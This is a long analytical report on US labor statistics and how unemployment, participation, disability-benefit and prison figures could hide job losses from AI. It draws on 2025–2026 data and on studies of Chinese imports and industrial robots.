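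Over the year as a whole, the prime-age series supports Wolfers. The employment ratio was 80.7 percent in both December 2025 and November 2026, the same as its 2023 average. With a prime-age unemployment rate of 3.6 percent in October, that ratio implies a participation rate of about 83.7 percent, which matches the rate for August and September 2025 in FRED's *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026). If discouraged workers had caused the year's fall in unemployment, prime-age participation should have fallen too.

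The summer drop is harder to explain. Half a point of the prime-age ratio is around 650,000 people, and June's ratio was lower than any recorded between August 2024 and February 2025, when it ranged from 80.4 to 80.9 percent. Aging is far too slow to be the cause. Even if it caused all of the corrected 0.2-point fall in participation over the year, it would explain only about 0.1 of the 0.6 points lost between February and July. So the St. Louis Fed had good reason to single out prime-age workers, and Demos had good reason to distrust the falling unemployment rate.

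But the ratio was back at 80.7 percent by September. Either several hundred thousand people left work for a few months and returned, or the samples in early summer were unrepresentative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a change in the overall employment ratio as significant only if it is at least 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The prime-age ratio is based on about half as many people, so its threshold is probably a little higher, and a half-point drop is close to it. Three or four months of low readings would be much better evidence than one that many people had left work, but even those may reverse, as they did in 2026.

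Wolfers somewhat overstates how long the share of prime-age adults in work has been flat. It averaged 79.9 percent in 2022, then rose, and has been level since 2023. His chart also cannot rule out that people of 23 or 58 gave up looking for work, because it covers only prime-age workers. For people of those ages, his argument depends on the flat rates within other groups, which could hide a change if the groups are too broad.

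A flat national ratio is also consistent with what Demos found about Black women. Black adults make up about 13 percent of the adult population, so Black women make up around 7 percent. If their employment ratio fell by 3 points and everyone else's stayed the same, the national ratio would fall by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

Figures for small groups are noisy, however. Demos acknowledges this, and it cites an 11.5-point fall in participation over three months among Black mothers aged 25 to 54 with children under five. A real fall of that size would be a disaster for those families, but such a large change in a small group probably includes some sampling error. The unemployment rate for all Black workers also moved sharply, falling from 7.7 percent in February to 6.0 percent in August and then rising to 7.0 percent in September.

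### How many new jobs the economy needs

The number of jobs that employers must add each month to keep unemployment steady is called break-even job growth. If the labor force grows, the same share of the additional people must find work as of everyone else:

break-even job growth = monthly growth of the labor force × (1 − unemployment rate)

According to Berger, the labor force grew by more than 1 million in the year to November 2025 and by 337,000 in the following year, after correcting for the reset. The economy therefore needed at least 80,000 more jobs a month in the earlier year and only about 27,000 in the later one. These figures are rough because the formula uses the household survey's count of people, while monthly job counts come from the payroll survey.

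Recent data fit a low break-even number. Payrolls grew by an average of 58,000 a month in the six months to November, and the unemployment rate still fell by 0.27 percentage points. Wolfers says that 80,000 jobs a month, which used to sound disappointing, is now decent news.

Lower immigration is a large part of the reason. Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute estimate that more people left the United States than arrived in 2025. AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026) projects net migration of between −890,000 and −340,000 for 2026. The American population would shrink at the midpoint of that range, for the first time in more than a century, according to *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (Brown, 2026). *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (Gooding,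 2026) explains that net migration turned negative in 2025 mainly because arrivals fell, from about 4.7 million in 2024 to 2.6 million. Aging also holds down the labor force, as older workers retire.

November's loss of 6,000 jobs is 33,000 short of the break-even figure, a gain of 27,000. The payroll survey cannot reliably detect a difference that small, so the month gives little information about whether the labor market weakened. The Bureau's revisions to the previous two months were each larger than November's loss. It cut September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000.

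A payroll number means little without an assumption about the labor force, as forecasts for 2027 show. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects 31,000 new jobs a month, the Philadelphia Fed's survey of forecasters 62,800, and J.P. Morgan 137,000 or more. Their unemployment rate forecasts are much closer together, at 4.5, 4.3 and 4.1 percent.

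Slow job growth alone does not show that AI is replacing workers. The employment ratio is easier to interpret because people who leave the country drop out of both its numerator and its denominator, and it doesn't require an estimate of break-even job growth. Errors in the population estimates also distort the ratio less, since they affect both the numerator and the denominator. The survey's population totals for 2026 are projections, and if migration turns out lower than the Census Bureau assumed, the reset in January 2027 could cut the published counts again.

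But a shrinking supply of workers can also hide a fall in demand. If half a million employed prime-age immigrants leave and employers use AI to do their work instead of hiring replacements, the economy has half a million fewer jobs. Yet the prime-age ratio falls by less than 0.1 points, because nobody who stayed has lost work. The ratio is still accurate for deciding whether residents need income support, but it understates how much labor AI has replaced. The same employers might go on to cut jobs after the emigration stops.

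### Whom the ratio misses

The age limits exclude two groups that AI could affect early. A 22-year-old graduate who cannot find a first job in 2026 will not enter the prime-age ratio until 2029, and some of the best evidence of an effect so far concerns early-career workers in exposed occupations. When a 57-year-old takes early retirement as her employer automates her department, the ratio does not change. Separate ratios for ages 20 to 24 and 55 to 64 would cover both groups, though schooling and normal retirement would make them harder to interpret.

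Every job held by a prime-age adult counts equally. An architect whose week shrinks from 40 hours to 10 still counts as employed, and so does one who moves to a job at half the pay. People who work part time because they cannot get full-time work count the same as full-time workers.

Opposite changes in men's and women's employment can also offset each other. The participation rate of prime-age men was once 95 percent and has dropped well below that, according to Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* (2026). If the employment ratio for men fell by 2 points while the ratio for women rose by 2, the combined figure would barely move. AI could produce the opposite pattern, because women hold more than 70 percent of administrative support jobs, many of which consist of work that AI can do. Similar offsets occur within other groups. Economic Policy Institute's *Despite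 a softening labor market, Latina workers continue to register record-high employment* (2026) found record employment among Latina workers in 2026 but no similar gains for young Hispanic workers.

Publishing the ratio separately for men and women fixes this with little loss of precision, since each half of the sample is still large. Finer splits by age, race and education are more informative, but the figures soon become noisy and hard to interpret, like those for Black mothers.

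### The detachment rate

The employment ratio does not distinguish someone between jobs from someone who has not worked in years. *The Long-Term Rise of Labor Market Detachment* (Abel and Deitz, 2024), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed a measure that does. The detachment rate is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have been out of the labor force for more than a year. Abel and Deitz calculate it from a longer questionnaire that accompanies the household survey once a year, excluding students, members of the armed forces and people living in group quarters.

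People start to count as detached at about the point when they drop out of even the broadest official unemployment measures, a year after their last job search. Unlike the broader unemployment measures, the detachment rate does not depend on whether people say they want a job.

Before the pandemic, detachment changed in ways that the unemployment rate did not reflect. Unemployment as a share of the prime-age population averaged about 5 percent between 1980 and 2019, with no clear trend. The approximate percentages for detachment were as follows.

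| | 1980 | 2000 | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 | – | 9 | 8 |
| Women | 27 | 16 | 22 | 20 |

The rate for women fell early on because many more of them took paid work. This hid the rise among men in the combined rate, which fell from around 16 percent in 1980 to 11 percent in 2000 and then rose back above 15 percent by 2015. The rate for women also includes many who are raising children by choice, so changes in the rate are more informative than its level. It is best to track men and women separately.

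Education matters even more. Among men with a high school diploma or less, detachment tripled to over 14 percent between 1980 and 2019, while it stayed low among college graduates. Past losses of routine factory and clerical work mainly affected people without degrees. AI can also do much of the work graduates do, and a lasting rise in detachment among them would stand out because so few have been detached in the past.

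The rate is too slow to serve as an early warning, because the data are annual and someone who leaves the labor force in January 2027 cannot count as detached until 2028. It is better suited to checking whether a dip like the one in the summer of 2026 left people permanently out of work. It misses displaced workers who return to full-time education, because Abel and Deitz exclude students.

The survey asks detached people for the main reason they did not work in the past year, such as illness or disability, looking after home or family, being unable to find work, retirement, or some other reason. Abel and Deitz found that most of the rise in detachment came from a growing share of people reporting illness or disability, with a smaller contribution from early retirement. They suggest that a lack of opportunity may explain some of these answers, since detachment rose more in places with weak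 local economies. For example, if a worker with a bad back manages a desk job for years and stops working only when that job disappears, the survey would record the reason as ill health.

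## Disability benefits and imprisonment

A worker with a bad back who loses a desk job may claim disability benefits, and someone else who loses a job may end up in prison. Both disappear from the unemployment count. People on disability benefits are usually outside the labor force but still part of the population used to calculate the official rates, while prisoners are excluded from both.

The table applies both outcomes to the million lost jobs, using the October 2026 counts. A million is large enough to make the effects visible, but it is not a forecast of how many people AI will send to prison. All figures are percentages.

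| What the million people do | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Employment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their jobs | 4.14 | 61.91 | 59.35 |
| Lose their jobs and search | 4.73 | 61.91 | 58.99 |
| Lose their jobs and go onto disability benefits | 4.17 | 61.55 | 58.99 |
| Lose their jobs and go to prison | 4.17 | 61.77 | 59.20 |

When people who lose their jobs go onto disability benefits, the unemployment rate excludes them, but the employment ratio still falls. If they go to prison instead, the unemployment rate also excludes them, and the employment ratio falls only about two-fifths as much. If the million people were already jobless when they went to prison, their imprisonment would raise the ratio from 58.99 to 59.20 percent, although nobody had found work.

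### How disability insurance screens applicants

Social Security Disability Insurance pays monthly benefits to workers whose health prevents them from doing substantial work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI)* (2026), applicants must usually have worked in jobs that pay into Social Security for about a quarter of their adult lives, and for five of the ten years before they became disabled. Younger workers can qualify with less work history, but a graduate who never finds a first job gets nothing from this program. The condition must be likely to last at least a year or end in death, and the program pays nothing for partial disability.

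The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) describes how officials decide each case:

1. Does the applicant earn more than a set limit, which is $1,690 a month for most people in 2026? If so, they refuse the claim.
2. Is the condition severe and long-lasting? If not, they refuse.
3. Does it match an official list of conditions that rule out any work? If so, they approve.
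4. If it does not match, can the applicant still do a job they held in the past five years? If so, they refuse.
5. Could the applicant adjust to any other job that exists in significant numbers in the country, given their age, education and experience? They refuse if the answer is yes and approve if it is no.

Among workers who applied in 2022, the last step accounted for 47.0 percent of approvals and 35.8 percent of refusals. So almost half of the successful applicants did not qualify on medical grounds alone, and their claims depended on what work they could still do.

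Officials do not consider whether such a job exists near the applicant's home, whether any employer has a vacancy, or whether anyone would hire the applicant. Under the rules, a shortage of jobs is therefore no reason to grant benefits. Applications still rise when jobs disappear, because more people find it worthwhile to apply.

### Why people apply after losing a job

The economists Autor and Duggan explain this with a small model in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003). Each person values working more if the pay is good and less if the job hurts. Disability benefits also have value, but nobody can claim them while working, and an application may fail. A worker can quit and apply at once, keep the job and apply only if it ends, or never apply and look for another job if this one ends.

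If the benefit is worth 1 per period and unemployment is worth nothing, two cutoffs separate these choices:

lower cutoff = βp ÷ (1 − β(1 − p))

upper cutoff = (p ÷ q) × (1 − β(1 − q − s)) ÷ (1 − β(1 − p))

Here p is the chance that an application succeeds in a given period, q is the chance that a job seeker finds work, s is the chance that a worker loses their job, and β is the weight people put on the next period relative to this one. With Autor and Duggan's illustrative values (β = 0.9, p = 0.5, q = 0.5 and s = 0.1), the cutoffs are 0.82 and 1.16. People whose job is worth less than 0.82 quit to apply, and people whose job is worth more than 1.16 never apply. Those in between apply only if they lose their job. Some of them would rather work than receive the benefit, but once they are out of work, they expect to do better by applying than by going through a long job search.

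If the chance of finding work, q, is halved to 0.25, the upper cutoff rises to 1.51, while the lower one, which does not depend on q, stays the same. The range of people who would apply after losing a job doubles in width, even though neither their health nor the rules have changed. AI could have this effect if it made it harder for a laid-off clerk to find another job.

The model assumes that people who keep their jobs also keep the same pay. If AI lowered their pay, some of them would quit to apply for disability benefits too.

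### The 1984 reform and the unemployment rate

In the late 1970s the Social Security Administration tightened its standards because the number of beneficiaries was growing fast. The share of applicants it approved fell from 45 percent in 1976 to 32 percent in 1980. Congress then ordered it to review existing cases more often, and over three years the agency stopped benefits for more than 380,000 people, 40 percent of those it reviewed. The reviews took place during a deep recession, and seventeen states eventually refused to cooperate.

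Congress reversed course in 1984 with a law that required officials to give more weight to pain, to evidence from the applicant's own doctor, and to how well people with mental illness could function at work. Several minor conditions could now together count as a disability.

Benefits also became more generous relative to low pay, without anyone planning it. The benefit formula replaces a larger share of low earnings than of high ones, and its brackets rise with the average wage. As low-paid workers fell further behind the average, the formula replaced a larger share of their pay. For men aged 55 to 61 at the tenth percentile of earnings, the benefit would have replaced 52 percent of pay in 1979 and 74 percent in 1999. At the ninetieth percentile, the share rose only from 20 to 24 percent.

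To see how this affected people who lost work, Autor and Duggan predicted each state's job losses from its mix of industries and how those industries fared in the rest of the country. This isolates losses caused by weaker demand rather than by people deciding to stop working. Between 1978 and 1984, when the employment ratio of high school dropouts fell by one point, unemployment accounted for 0.54 points and labor force exit for 0.46 points. After 1984, labor force exit accounted for essentially all of the fall. Disability applications also became two to three times as responsive to job losses.

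From this they estimated how far the disability program had lowered measured unemployment by 1998. The typical dropout in 1984 worked in an industry whose share of employment then shrank by 8.53 points. Their preferred estimate is that the share of such losses that led to labor force exit rose by 0.34 after the reform, so 8.53 × 0.34 = 2.90 percent of dropouts would otherwise have been unemployed. Dropouts made up 12.1 percent of adults aged 25 to 64, and 80.3 percent of all adults that age were in the labor force:

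2.90 × 0.121 ÷ 0.803 = 0.44 percentage points

The unemployment rate for this age group was 3.4 percent in 1998, so without the change it would have been about 3.8 percent. That is a sizable amount of masking from a single program, but the figure is rough. The 0.34 has a standard error of 0.16, which alone makes any effect from almost zero to about 0.85 points plausible. The estimate also combines the effects of easier screening and more generous benefits, and the data are for states rather than individuals, so they cannot show that the people who lost jobs were the ones who claimed benefits.

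Until 1987, Dutch officials could assume that a partly disabled person without a job was jobless because of the disability, and could award a full benefit on that basis. A shortage of work thus counted directly in the applicant's favor, which American law does not allow. By around 1990, roughly 900,000 of the country's 15 million people were on disability benefits. Employers and unions both found these benefits an easier way to part with older workers than layoffs. New claims fell steeply in the 2000s, after the government made employers pay for two years of sick leave and tightened the disability assessments.

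### Whether this exit is still open

Autor and Duggan projected that the share of American adults on disability insurance would grow by another 40 percent over the following decade or so. The program did grow quickly for some years. New awards to disabled workers rose from 610,700 in 2000 to 775,244 in 2004, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2022*. But by 2020 they had fallen to 619,636, according to the 2020 edition of the same report, published in 2021.

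The total number of disabled workers the program pays is now falling too, from 7.15 million in October 2025 (Social Security Administration's *Monthly Statistical Snapshot, October 2025* (2025)) to 6.99 million in July 2026 (Social Security Administration's *Monthly Statistical Snapshot, July 2026* (2026)). That is still well above the 5.3 million in 2001, though the population has grown since then.

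The number of beneficiaries can fall even if the program has not become harder to get into, because most people who leave it do so at full retirement age, when their disability benefit becomes a retirement benefit. New applications and awards are better evidence, and these are also low. The Social Security Administration (2026) gives "continued low applications and awards" as the main reason it expects the disability fund to stay solvent.

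The model predicts few disability benefit applications when jobs are easy to find. The low number of applications with unemployment at 4 percent is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if many older office workers lost their jobs at once.

The rules have changed less than the numbers. Officials now consider only the past five years of work instead of fifteen, so an old job is less likely to count against an applicant. The agency dropped a much bigger change in the other direction, a planned rule that was expected to alter how age and education count, according to Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute had estimated that a rule of this kind could cut eligibility among new applicants by up to 20 percent, and by up to 30 percent for those aged 50 and over, AARP reports. About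 80 percent of disabled workers on the program are at least 50.

The Social Security Administration is still making smaller changes to the disability program. Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026) reports that in October the agency clarified how officials should treat people who can do some sedentary work but not the full range of it. The agency's *2026 Long Range Disability Assumptions* (2026) projects that slightly more people will leave the program as recovered, because the agency can now check beneficiaries against payroll data automatically.

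The list of jobs that officials consult when they decide claims could matter more than any of this. It comes from a Labor Department dictionary of occupations last updated in 1991. The agency has spent more than $300 million on a replacement but has not fully adopted it. If AI removed many desk jobs, the old dictionary would still list them, and officials could keep refusing applicants because they were fit for work that hardly anyone did. Switching to a current list could then raise approvals sharply in a single year, and the increase would reflect the new list as much as any new job losses.

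Disability benefits are about as available as they were in the 1990s to an older, low-paid worker with a real health problem, but they are much less attractive to many of the people whose work AI can do. The average benefit in July was $1,635 a month, or about $19,600 a year, which would replace only a small part of an experienced accountant's salary.

### Counting prisoners

The sociologists Bruce Western and Katherine Beckett argued in 1999 that the low American unemployment of the 1980s and 1990s was partly due to the growth of prisons. Imprisonment lowered the measured rate in the short run by taking working-age men out of the count, but it raised unemployment in the long run because former prisoners struggled to find work. Western and Becky Pettit (2000) then recalculated employment ratios, counting inmates as jobless. They found a wider employment gap between Black and white men than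 the household survey showed, especially among young men who had not finished high school.

The economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger (1999) studied the national unemployment rate and found a much smaller effect, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points since the mid-1980s. This is plausible because Autor and Duggan put the rise in the state prison population between 1984 and 1998 at a number equal to 0.46 percent of adults aged 18 to 64. If half of those additional prisoners would otherwise have had jobs and a fifth would have been looking for work, the unemployment rate would have been only about 0.1 points higher.

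Excluding prisoners from the household survey can have a small effect on the national employment ratio but a large one on the ratio for young Black men, because imprisonment is concentrated in a few groups. In a hypothetical group of 100 young men, 35 have jobs, 35 do not, and 30 are in prison. The survey covers only the 70 who are not in prison, so the published employment ratio is 50 percent, compared with 35 percent if prisoners are included. If ten of the jobless men then go to prison, the published ratio rises to 58 percent, even though the share of the whole group with a job is still 35 percent.

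The same correction works for the country as a whole:

adjusted employment ratio = employed ÷ (civilian noninstitutional population + inmates)

The Bureau of Justice Statistics counted about 1.9 million people in American prisons and local jails in 2023. Adding them to the October 2026 population gives an employment-population ratio of 163.6 ÷ (275.7 + 1.9) = 58.9 percent, about 0.4 points below the published figure. If three-quarters of inmates are between 25 and 54, the prime-age ratio falls more, from 80.7 to about 79.8 percent. The ratio for prime-age men falls from roughly 86 to 84 percent, since nine in ten inmates are men.

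Counting all inmates as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate from 4.1 to 5.2 percent. This is much harder to defend than adjusting the employment ratio, because inmates cannot take a job, and many would be working or not looking for work if they were free. Adjusting the employment ratio requires no guess about what inmates would otherwise be doing.

These corrections change the level of the ratio, but imprisonment would hide AI's effects only by changing the trend, and it can't be hiding much at the moment. The number of inmates has fallen from about 2.3 million in 2008, so more people have since returned to the survey population than have left it for prison. If half of the net 400,000 people who returned have found jobs, their return has lowered the published employment ratio by about a hundredth of a point. A new rise in imprisonment could make the adjustment important again, mostly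 for men without degrees.

### After release

Former prisoners are back in the survey population, and many of them do not work. *The Declining Labor Market Prospects of Less-Educated Men* (Binder and Bound, 2019) reviews the evidence, including an estimate that between 6.0 and 7.7 percent of prime-age men in 2014 had been in prison at some point. The share was around 20 percent among Black men and between 26.6 and 30.1 percent among high school dropouts.

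A simple comparison of men with and without a criminal record would exaggerate the effect of prison, because men who go to prison often had trouble finding work beforehand. The best studies compare defendants whom courts randomly assigned to harsher or more lenient judges. In Harris County, Texas, Mueller-Smith (2015) found that each additional year of incarceration lowered the chance of being employed after release by 3.6 percentage points. The drop was much larger for felony defendants who had steady earnings before they were charged. A study in Michigan found similar results.

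Binder and Bound decline to make even a crude national estimate from this, because the effects vary so much between groups and the studies cover only defendants whose sentence depended on the judge. As a rough illustration, if 7 percent of prime-age men had served two years each, and the Texas figure applied to all of them, the employment ratio for prime-age men would be about half a percentage point lower. That is as large as the dip in the ratio for all prime-age adults in the summer of 2026, but it would have come from sentences that courts handed down years earlier.

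### How much lost work these exits hide

Some people argue that technology has been destroying jobs for decades and that disability benefits and prisons have kept those losses out of the statistics. Most of the evidence concerns men. Labor force participation among prime-age men fell from 97.2 percent in 1960 to 88.2 percent in 2015, a drop equal to about 5.5 million men.

In *Technological Unemployment* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the blogger Scott Alexander, who stresses that he is not an economist, assumed that a lack of suitable jobs caused half of the rise in disability and a quarter of the rise in all other reasons for not working. On those assumptions, employment problems explain about 3 of the 10 percentage points by which men's participation had fallen since the 1960s. Alexander could not think of reasonable assumptions under which they would explain more than half of the fall.

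The conclusion depends on fractions that are guesses. Disability had risen from about 2 to 6 percent of prime-age men. If three-quarters of that rise and half of everything else came from a lack of suitable jobs, the total would be 6 points out of 10, which is not obviously unreasonable. Alexander himself cites a survey in which 96 percent of people on disability gave health as a reason for being out of work, but 46 percent also said there were no good jobs available. He also reads Autor and Duggan as showing that the 1984 reform caused almost all of the rise in disability, but they name falling demand for less-skilled workers as one of the causes.

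Binder and Bound take a more careful approach to disability by asking how many beneficiaries would be in the labor force if the program did not exist. Compared with beneficiaries, people with health problems who never applied were about 50 percentage points more likely to work, and rejected applicants were about 30 points more likely. Because applying may itself keep people out of work, they also add an allowance for rejected applicants. They conclude that each additional beneficiary means at most 0.8 additional men outside the labor force.

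Even with this generous assumption, disability insurance explains at most a quarter of the rise in non-participation between 1975–84 and 2008–17 among high school graduates aged 45 to 54. It explains little for graduates under 45 and almost nothing for high school dropouts of any prime age.

The result for dropouts is surprising because Autor and Duggan found the large effect in that group. Part of the difference is probably that the studies compared different people. Autor and Duggan studied a shorter period and included women and people up to 64. Immigrants also grew from roughly 5 to 40 percent of male workers without a high school diploma. Immigrants without diplomas are more likely to work than dropouts born in the United States, and they cannot claim disability insurance for their first five years. Their arrival would hold down the share of dropouts on benefits even if American-born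 dropouts were still leaving work for the program. This disagreement is a good reason not to apply the half-point estimate from the 1990s to the present.

Most men who are out of work do not live on disability benefits. Binder and Bound looked at men without a college education who had worked no more than 13 weeks in a year. Among those aged 45 to 54, their own disability benefits were the household's largest source of income in 25 to 30 percent of cases, and the share was much smaller among younger men. Most of the men relied on the income of a partner, parent or other relative. An analyst who looked for displaced workers only on the disability rolls would miss most of them.

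Not all of these men leave the labor force permanently. Among white high school graduates who stopped working, 51 percent had returned after three months and 77 percent after a year.

Weaker demand clearly contributed to the decline. After inflation, hourly pay for the typical prime-age man with only a high school diploma fell by 18.2 percent between 1973 and 2015, much worse than Winship's figure for the median man. But participation kept falling in the late 1990s, when these men's pay was rising. Binder and Bound think falling marriage rates are part of the explanation, since a man with no family to support has less reason to take a bad job. They add that poor job prospects make men less likely to marry. If so, job losses could keep lowering participation long after the layoffs, and people's answers to survey questions about why they are not working would not reveal that the decline began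 with their employers.

Imprisonment fits the timing of the decline in participation even less well, because participation among Black men and high school dropouts began to fall decades before the prison population began to rise sharply. Autor and Duggan compared states and found no significant relationship between the growth of imprisonment and the participation of high school dropouts.

Sentencing laws and benefit rules can also change the number of people in prison or on disability benefits when the demand for labor has not changed, or has moved the other way. In the early 1980s, the disability rolls shrank during a severe recession because the government was removing people. After 1984, awards rose by a third from their low point while the economy was recovering. Anyone who judged the demand for labor by the disability rolls would have been wrong about its direction both times.

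## How the indicators behaved in past job losses

Chinese imports and industrial robots both reduced the demand for American factory workers from the 1990s on. Economists have estimated the resulting job losses, so we can check which labor market indicators would have revealed them. In both cases, most of the lost employment showed up as more people outside the labor force, and only about a quarter as higher unemployment.

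### Comparing places that were more and less exposed

National figures cannot isolate the effect of imports, because interest rates, technology and much else change in the same years. Researchers therefore compare commuting zones, which are groups of counties that approximate a local labor market. The mainland United States has 722 of them. Some had many workers in industries that China was about to enter, and others had few. The comparison starts with a measure of each area's exposure:

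exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports per American worker in that industry)

If 5 percent of a town's workers make furniture, and imports of Chinese furniture grow by $40,000 for every American furniture worker, furniture adds 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000 per worker to the town's exposure. The researchers estimate how changes in employment, pay and other outcomes differed between more and less exposed areas, after adjusting for differences in education, age and the overall share of factory work.

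Exposure depends on the industries an area had at the start, so a town's later decline cannot affect its exposure. Imports might still have grown because Americans wanted more of a product, rather than because China got better at making it, so *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) predicts American imports from China using the growth of Chinese imports in other rich countries. The method also compares factory towns with each other, as well as with the rest of the country. Manufacturing's share of local jobs explains only about a quarter of the variation in exposure, and most of the rest depends on whether the local factories made things like toys and furniture or goods that China hardly exported.

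### What Chinese imports did to each indicator

Exposure rose by $1,140 per worker in the average area between 1990 and 2000, and by another $1,839 between 2000 and 2007. The table gives the estimated effects of a $1,000 rise over a decade. The shares are percentages of the population aged 16 to 64.

| Indicator | Effect of $1,000 more imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Share employed in manufacturing | −0.60 points |
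| Share employed in other industries | −0.18 points (not statistically significant) |
| Share unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Share outside the labor force | +0.55 points |
| Share on disability insurance | +0.08 points |
| Average weekly pay | −0.8 percent |
| Disability insurance payments per resident | +$8.40 |

The employment ratio fell by 0.77 points. Unemployment accounts for 29 percent of that and exit from the labor force for 71 percent.

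The unemployment rate rose, but much less than the loss of work would suggest. In an area where 70 percent of working-age adults have jobs and 4 percent are unemployed, the unemployment rate is 5.4 percent. The effects in the table would raise it to 5.7 percent. If everyone who lost work had kept looking for a job, it would have reached 6.5 percent. An analyst who relied on the unemployment rate would have seen a problem but underestimated its size by about two-thirds.

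Exit from the labor force made up 84 percent of the fall in employment among people aged 50 to 64 and 68 percent among those under 35, so early retirement is not the main explanation for these exits.

The study measured changes over many years in the number of people in each group and did not follow individual workers. Someone who lost a job in 2001, searched for two years and then gave up would count as having left the labor force by 2007. The unemployment rate may therefore have been a better guide in the first months after a factory closed than by the end of the decade.

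Average weekly pay in manufacturing did not change measurably, but pay in the rest of the local economy fell by 0.8 percent. Autor and colleagues suggest that the most productive factory workers kept their jobs, which would keep the average from falling, or that factories responded to competition by becoming more productive. Outside manufacturing, displaced workers competed for jobs in shops and services just as their neighbors had less to spend. If AI displaced claims adjusters, the average pay of the remaining adjusters could stay steady, so it would make sense to check pay in the jobs that former adjusters might apply for.

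Disability insurance rolls grew by about one person for every ten who lost work, so they are a useful supporting indicator for the period but would have missed most of the loss on their own. Spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lose jobs to imports, rose by only 23 cents per resident, less than a thirtieth of the rise in disability payments. A count of the workers the government officially recognized as harmed by trade would have shown almost none of the damage. An official count of layoffs due to AI could fail in the same way.

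### Jobs came back before employment ratios did

Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but its effects on employment lasted much longer. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) followed the same kind of areas until 2019. They estimate that imports had lowered the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, and that 86 percent of this loss still showed up as a lower overall employment ratio. Few people had moved away, and the population of exposed areas fell measurably only among immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39.

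Other researchers dispute how long the losses lasted. Bloom and colleagues (2019) used Census Bureau records of individual workplaces and found large net job losses up to 2007 but none between 2007 and 2015. Autor and colleagues did not find such a recovery in the average area, but they confirmed that places with many educated residents eventually more than made up their losses, while places with few did not.

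Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. In *Places versus people* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues linked workers' earnings records to census data and found that the number of jobs in exposed areas more than recovered after 2010. According to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, overall employment had grown by about 2 percentage points by 2019. Yet employment ratios in these areas fell more than elsewhere. Both can be true if the population grows faster than the number of jobs. A town with 1,000 adults and 700 jobs has an employment ratio of 70 percent. If it grows to 1,100 adults and 740 jobs, the number of jobs rises by 6 percent but the ratio falls to 67 percent.

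The new jobs were mostly in low-paying services such as retail, restaurants and hotels, and they went largely to young adults and immigrants starting their first American job. Very few former factory workers took them, but a payroll count would still have shown a full recovery. The employment ratio was a better indicator here, but it could also recover if newcomers found work while the original workers stayed jobless. Only records that follow the same people over time can rule that out.

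These linked records also qualify the finding that most of the lost employment showed up as a rise in people outside the labor market. Autor and colleagues report that most of the original factory workers stayed in the labor market, though their earnings never fully recovered. The 71 percent describes the net change in an area's population, so it includes young people who never started work because the factory was gone. It does not mean that seven in ten laid-off workers stopped looking for a job.

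### Industrial robots

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) used almost the same design to study industrial robots. It measured an area's exposure by combining the area's original mix of industries with the spread of robots in each industry in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. American employers added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. The estimated effects of that increase are as follows.

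| | In an exposed area, relative to an unexposed one | In the country as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Employment ratio | −0.39 points | −0.2 points |
| Wages | −0.77 percent | −0.42 percent |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | about 3.3 |

The national effect is smaller because robots make goods cheaper for buyers everywhere and the profits go to owners who may live far from the factory. Of the additional people without work, about three-quarters had left the labor force and a quarter were unemployed, close to the split for Chinese imports. Disability and retirement benefits rose too.

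Average pay rises when low-paid workers lose their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly corrected for this by comparing wages within 250 groups defined by age, sex, education and race. The correction doesn't account for differences within a group, such as when the least productive welders lose their jobs first.

The main weakness of the study is its dependence on the car industry, whose share of local jobs explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure to robots. Anything else that hurt car towns after 1990 could look like an effect of robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated car-industry robots from the rest, they found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment ratio by 0.46 points in the car industry and 0.37 points elsewhere. The similarity is reassuring, but the margin of error on the second figure is nearly twice as wide. They also found that exposed areas had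 not already been falling behind between 1970 and 1990. This makes a long decline an unlikely explanation, but a new problem could still have hit carmakers in the same years as the robots.

The estimates also depend on the comparison used. The estimated employment effects would be about 30 percent smaller without an adjustment for how much light manufacturing an area had. Graetz and Michaels (2018) used the same robot data to compare industries across countries and found that robots raised wages, though they too found fewer jobs for low-skilled workers.

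The local effect of robots on employment is fairly well established, but the national estimate is the least certain of all because it comes from a model of how areas trade with each other. In their 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the national effect at between 0.18 and 0.34 percentage points and preferred the higher figure, which equals 5.6 jobs per robot. In the published version, their preferred figure fell to 0.2 points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, although the local estimate hardly changed.

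### Explaining the fall in the national employment ratio

The share of American adults in work fell from 64.3 percent in 1999 to 60.4 percent in 2018. *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* (Abraham and Kearney, 2020) estimates that changes in the mix of ages and sexes would have lowered the ratio by 3.8 points on their own, about the size of the whole fall. Falling employment among people aged 16 to 54 lowered it by another 2.7 points, but the overall ratio did not show this loss because rising employment among older people and related shifts added about as much back.

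Abraham and Kearney then took the best available estimate for each possible cause and applied it to how much that cause had changed:

- For Chinese imports, they used an estimate of 2.37 million lost jobs, which is worth 0.92 points of the employment ratio.
- For robots, they multiplied an increase of about 200,000 machines by 5.6 jobs each, which gives 1.1 million jobs or 0.43 points.
- They rank disability insurance below these two, as less important but "not inconsequential."
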